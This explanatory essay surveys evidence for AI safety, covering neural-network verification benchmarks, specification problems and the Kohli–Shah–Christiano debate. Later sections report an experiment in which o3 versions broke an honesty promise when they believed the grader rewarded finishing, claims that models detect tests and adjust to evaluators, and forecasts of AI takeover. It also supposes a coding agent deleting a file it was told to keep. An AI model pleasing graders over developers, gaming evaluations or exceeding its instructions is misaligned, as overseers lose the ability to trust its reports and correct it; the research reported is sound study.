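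Work on language is at an even earlier stage. One benchmark concerns chatbots that should recognise when a user asks whether they are human, or asks for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right class to every point in a box drawn around several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, which determines where a new rewording lands. Nothing in the competition comes close to a proof about the general behaviour of a chatbot with billions of parameters.

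Verification works much better on small networks with few inputs and a clear job. A long-standing benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state properties that mean something to a pilot. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per check.

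Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must produce an input that breaks the property. That check fails if every tool misses the same violation, so some benchmarks contain planted violations that are hard to find. A subtler problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary can fall on either side of it depending on the machine.

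### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to far more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, under Dalrymple to develop the approach.

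Under the proposal, a powerful AI could design a simpler controller for, say, a power grid, along with a proof that the controller is safe. People would then need to check only the controller and its proof, rather than the inner workings of a giant network. This would avoid much of the difficulty of verifying large networks, but the safety guarantee would depend more on the accuracy of the world model.

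Andrew Dickson challenged that point in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argued that a proof guarantees facts about a model of the world, and that nobody has accurate enough models of biology or human society, or complete enough measurements, to turn those facts into strong guarantees about what will happen.

The competition's benchmarks include small working examples of a similar idea, and they support both sides. In one, a verifier tries to prove that a controller with a few hundred parameters will keep a simulated drone stable. Another small network, trained to approximate the physics, simulates the drone's motion. This model is simple enough to make a proof feasible, but its simplicity also means the proof may not hold for a real drone in a gust of wind. For a drone, engineers can measure the model's error and leave a safety margin. It is much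 harder to see how they would do this for an AI that advises millions of people, so Dickson's objection seems strongest for the systems that worry people most.

### Checking what an AI system produces

Proof has advanced much faster as a way to check AI systems' work. AI models now write research-level mathematics in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program can check every step of an argument. The check doesn't depend on how the model works or why it chose a step, so a proof that passes shows the theorem is true even if the model is unreliable. Programmers can check code the same way by specifying what a function must do and asking a model for both the function and a proof that it meets the specification.

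Most AI-written code comes without such a proof. An example is vibecheck, the tool that finished second in the 2026 competition. A team at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The organisers judged it by its answers, as they did the other tools.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant, just as with the pendulum. A checked proof also covers only one piece of work, so a coding agent could write a provably correct function and, in the same session, delete a file it had been told to keep.

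## Evidence from argument: stating what we want, and present and future risks

Tests and proofs both start from a specification that somebody has already written. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli made four arguments, none of which rests on an experiment. He argued that writing the specification would be harder than checking whether a system meets it, that software engineers had faced these problems before, that safety work does not slow progress, and that near-term and long-term risks are basically alike.

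The main replies come from Paul Christiano, in the interview that Bensinger excerpted, and from Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of safety research. Shah now heads Google DeepMind's work on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do.

### Saying what the task is

Wiblin asked whether anyone would be able to formally verify the machine learning systems people want to use. Kohli thought a more pertinent question was whether people could say what they wanted, because "you can only verify what you can specify". He saw no fundamental barrier to verification, and noted that researchers had solved hard search and optimisation problems before.

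Kohli thinks a network can do well on a data set without having solved the task the data set represents. A high score on ImageNet, for example, doesn't mean that a network has solved image recognition. The choice of score matters too. Software can transcribe speech quickly and quite accurately, but nobody would rely on it at a United Nations meeting where one wrong word could start a war.

People get round this by sharing concepts. Suppose someone asks a friend to watch for cars and explains that a car has four wheels. When a child goes by on a four-wheeled scooter, the friend asks whether that counts. "No, bigger, and people sit inside" settles the question because the two already agree about nearly everything else. Labelled examples give a network none of that background. People can check a network against a concept if they can write it as an equation, like the pendulum's energy rule, but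 nobody has an equation for a concept like "cat".

Specifying what we want gets harder as the range of tasks grows. An aircraft collision adviser needs a specification language for little more than distances, speeds and turns. An AGI could in principle work on any problem, so its specification language would have to cover any task. Human language is the obvious candidate, but Kohli pointed out that a very different intelligence might have its own concepts. People would then need a translator, or would have to build the system to share their concepts. He agreed with Wiblin that one could test whether a system shares these concepts by changing the situation and checking that it still applies them correctly.

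Even a small, well-understood task can catch people out. In the comments under his newsletter, Shah described how new students often specify a program that sorts a list. They require the output A to satisfy

A[i] < A[j] whenever i < j

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. So does a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. The students forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. Their rule also excludes the right answer for any list with a repeated number, since 3 is not less than 3. Replacing < with ≤ and requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input fixes these problems. A student can tell when the specification is complete because sorting, unlike "being a good assistant", has an agreed definition.

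Kohli's team hoped in 2019 that systems would learn the missing parts of a specification from people's feedback. Developers now do something close to this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits Paul Christiano with inventing (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model earns rewards for answers that the second rates highly. Developers then don't have to write everything down, but the ratings serve as the specification, so a model can earn rewards for answers that match the grader's judgement even where it differs from what people want.

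### What the history of software supports

Kohli took encouragement from software engineering. Windows used to crash so often that its "Blue Screen of Death" became famous, but after two or three decades of work on testing and verification, people expect operating systems to fail rarely. His other example was tools that check whether a program will eventually stop. These tools often look for a whole number that falls each time a loop repeats and cannot go below zero. If a tool finds one, the loop must end. If it doesn't, the loop may still end, just as a property may still hold when a sound but incomplete verifier fails to find a proof.

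He also warned, based on this history, that developers cannot assume a defect will stay hidden, because chance or an attacker will eventually expose it. Wiblin suggested that, unlike Windows, which stopped when it failed, a learning system might carry on doing something unintended. Kohli replied that ordinary programs can also go wrong without stopping, and that the underlying problem was the same.

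Shah liked the analogy and said it had shaped much of his thinking, but he thought it failed in an important way. A traffic light's mistake can kill people, but engineers can probably write down the safety rules, such as never showing green to two crossing streams of traffic. In long-term AI safety, mistakes could be extremely harmful and nobody can provide a formal specification. Shah saw this as a difference in kind from earlier problems. He suspected Kohli would disagree, but wasn't sure why.

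Shah's objection seems right. Software engineers did well with properties they could state exactly, such as termination, and with faults they could observe and repair after release. A very capable AI system might offer neither advantage if its first serious failure were irreversible. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in DeepMind's strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They recommend handling most harms by releasing a technology in stages and fixing what goes wrong, but they consider this insufficient for harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole and want precautions against those in advance.

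The analogy does support the more modest claim that incomplete methods can still be very useful. Kohli acknowledged that attackers still exploit software bugs after decades of work.

### Whether safety is a tax

Kohli compared safety work to wearing a seatbelt on a drive around the world. The belt hardly matters over one kilometre, but a driver who wears one is more likely to finish the whole journey. He contrasted this with the view, which he said many people hold, that safety work is a tax developers must pay on the way to building capable systems.

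As a made-up example, suppose each kilometre carries a probability p of a crash that ends the journey. The chance of such a crash over n kilometres is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 33 per cent over 40,000 kilometres, roughly the distance around the Earth. If the belt halves the risk per kilometre, the crash risk for the journey falls to about 18 per cent, so the chance of finishing rises from about 67 to 82 per cent.

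Wiblin made a comparison with bridge building, where no project has a separate team of engineers to make sure the bridge doesn't fall down, because staying up is part of being a bridge. Kohli agreed. According to the episode page, Stuart Russell had suggested retiring the term "AI safety research" if this view is right.

Both comparisons concern failures that stop builders from getting what they want. Christiano agreed that making AI systems do what people want is closely tied to making them more capable. But he distinguished work that changes when things happen from work that changes how they turn out. Suppose that dangerously capable systems would arrive in 2040 and reliable ways of controlling them in 2042. If everyone in AI works a little faster and both arrive three years earlier, the world is still exposed for two years, from 2037 to 2039. Average AI work therefore does almost nothing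 for safety in this sense. Narrowing the gap requires speeding up the control methods more than the systems.

Christiano concluded that people concerned with the long term should favour problems that companies won't have to solve to sell their products. A company has good reason to fix an assistant that misunderstands its customers, but much less reason to investigate one that behaves well now and might behave badly once it had more power. He didn't think people with long-term concerns should avoid ordinary AI jobs, which could build their skills for safety work later. He would also have welcomed a field twice the size if half its members cared about the long term.

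The evidence on whether safety is a tax is mixed. The provable ImageNet classifier from 2018 was far less accurate on unaltered images than the same design trained normally, which looks a lot like a tax. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah described a subtler problem. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and safety, and a change meant to improve one can unexpectedly disrupt others. He said a company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, even if it cares about them.

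Shah's view of the research itself is closer to Kohli's. He said that everyday alignment research, meaning work on making systems do what their developers intend, looks very similar to capabilities research. He therefore expects AI systems that speed up one to speed up the other, provided companies are willing to commit the computing power.

Christiano has become more worried about the speed of AI progress. In 2019 he thought that faster progress across all of AI was roughly neutral for the long term. According to Patel, by November 2026 Christiano was arguing that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he warned, China could steal a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

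### Understanding people without trying to help them

In 2019 DeepMind had what Kohli called sister safety teams. His own team worked on systems already in use or close to it. The technical AGI safety team worked on very hard problems that he expected to arise within a few years, as systems became much more powerful. The teams shared techniques, and he thought one team's "value alignment" meant much the same as the other's "specification consistency". The main exception he gave was the need for a language for instructing an AGI.

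Paul Christiano sees explaining a goal to a machine as largely a capabilities problem. A system that could predict perfectly when he would be happy with its work would have no trouble understanding his instructions. He was most concerned about systems that understand what he wants but "aren't trying to help Paul get what he wants". Such a system would pass Kohli's test for shared concepts, so the test would not detect the problem.

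Christiano still supported the work of Kohli's team. People may come to delegate a great deal to AI systems, and a single catastrophic failure could be impossible to recover from. Ordinary training covers only the cases that developers have collected. Testing and verification provide information about failures that have not happened yet, and he wanted researchers to learn the limits of both. He also emphasized interpretability, the study of how a network works internally.

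Christiano was less optimistic than he took Kohli to be. He thought people would more likely than not find a good solution, but he put the chance of failing and losing most of the future's value in the "tens of percent", while Kohli gave no figure.

DeepMind's 2025 strategy takes something from each of them. Shah and colleagues describe four areas of risk:

| Risk | What happens | Their example or explanation |
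|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm | A hacker gets help in attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance |
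| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations or systems interacting | No single person or system is at fault |

They say a system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if someone could in principle predict that reason from the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words.

The strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes, on the grounds that standard safety engineering, including testing, should make severe harm from them unlikely. Many of the failures Kohli's team studied would count as mistakes, such as a simulated humanoid falling over, because the system has no knowledge of what its developers wanted. DeepMind has in effect separated much of the 2019 engineering work from its main long-term worry, drawing the line roughly where Christiano did.

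However, specification remains central to the strategy's account of misalignment, which Shah and colleagues trace to two sources. In specification gaming, training rewards something the designers did not want, as with the empty list. In goal misgeneralisation, several goals fit the training data equally well and the system learns the wrong one, which is the danger Kohli saw in partial specifications. Shah and colleagues also keep adversarial training and stress tests, and treat formal methods as work that may prove useful over a longer period.

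### An experiment on pleasing the grader

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since tested whether training can produce the gap that Christiano described. This is hard to test because a model that wants to please its grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Telling the model that the grader and the developers disagree may not help, because the model may suspect a test.

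In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the model believed. They wrote large sets of fictional documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each preferred, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

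They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

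The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. To check whether training had simply made the model quicker to act on anything in the documents, the researchers ran similar comparisons on coding style across 14 tests. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties.

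The later version often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and sided with the grader anyway. This is a small, real example of a system that understands what its developers want and does something else, so better communication would not have fixed it. It also supports part of Kohli's argument, because the cause was an ordinary specification problem, training that rewarded high scores, and it appeared in a model that already existed.

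The result is less informative about finished products because the o3 versions had not been through the safety training that companies normally add. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a habit of chasing reward is far from an ambition to take over the world. Developers train models on tasks that might last a week or a month at most, so he would expect a model to learn to cheat for a high score within that time. He thinks such a habit could plausibly grow into a long-term goal, but does not expect it to by default.

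### Forecasts and what they rest on

Shah thinks existing methods will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. He has found no convincing argument that catastrophe is the likely outcome, and he expects many of the underlying problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them. He doesn't base this view on the good behaviour of current models, which he regards as weak evidence about future ones. His original worry was about systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, and current systems are mostly not like that. He also accepts that safety methods will at some point have to carry over from systems too weak to take control to systems strong enough to do so. A misaligned system could behave well until then.

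Christiano is now far more alarmed, and clearly expects the danger much sooner than he did in 2019. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). These numbers are not directly comparable with his "tens of percent" in 2019, which had no deadline.

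*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. He also told Patel that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Shah and Christiano are both specialists who know leading AI companies well, but they disagree widely. Their forecasts are informed judgements that no experiment can yet check the way repeated trials check how often a simulated figure falls.

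In DeepMind's strategy, the safety case for the models of 2025 did not depend on such forecasts. Shah and colleagues thought developers could rely on inability, meaning that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Developers can support that argument by testing what the model can do.

However, Shah and colleagues warned that this kind of argument "may stop applying soon". Developers would then have to show that they could catch harmful actions in time, that training had given the model the right goals, or that they understood the model well enough to certify its outputs without trying every input. Kohli wanted verification to certify outputs in this way, but according to DeepMind's strategy, the field is far from being able to do so.
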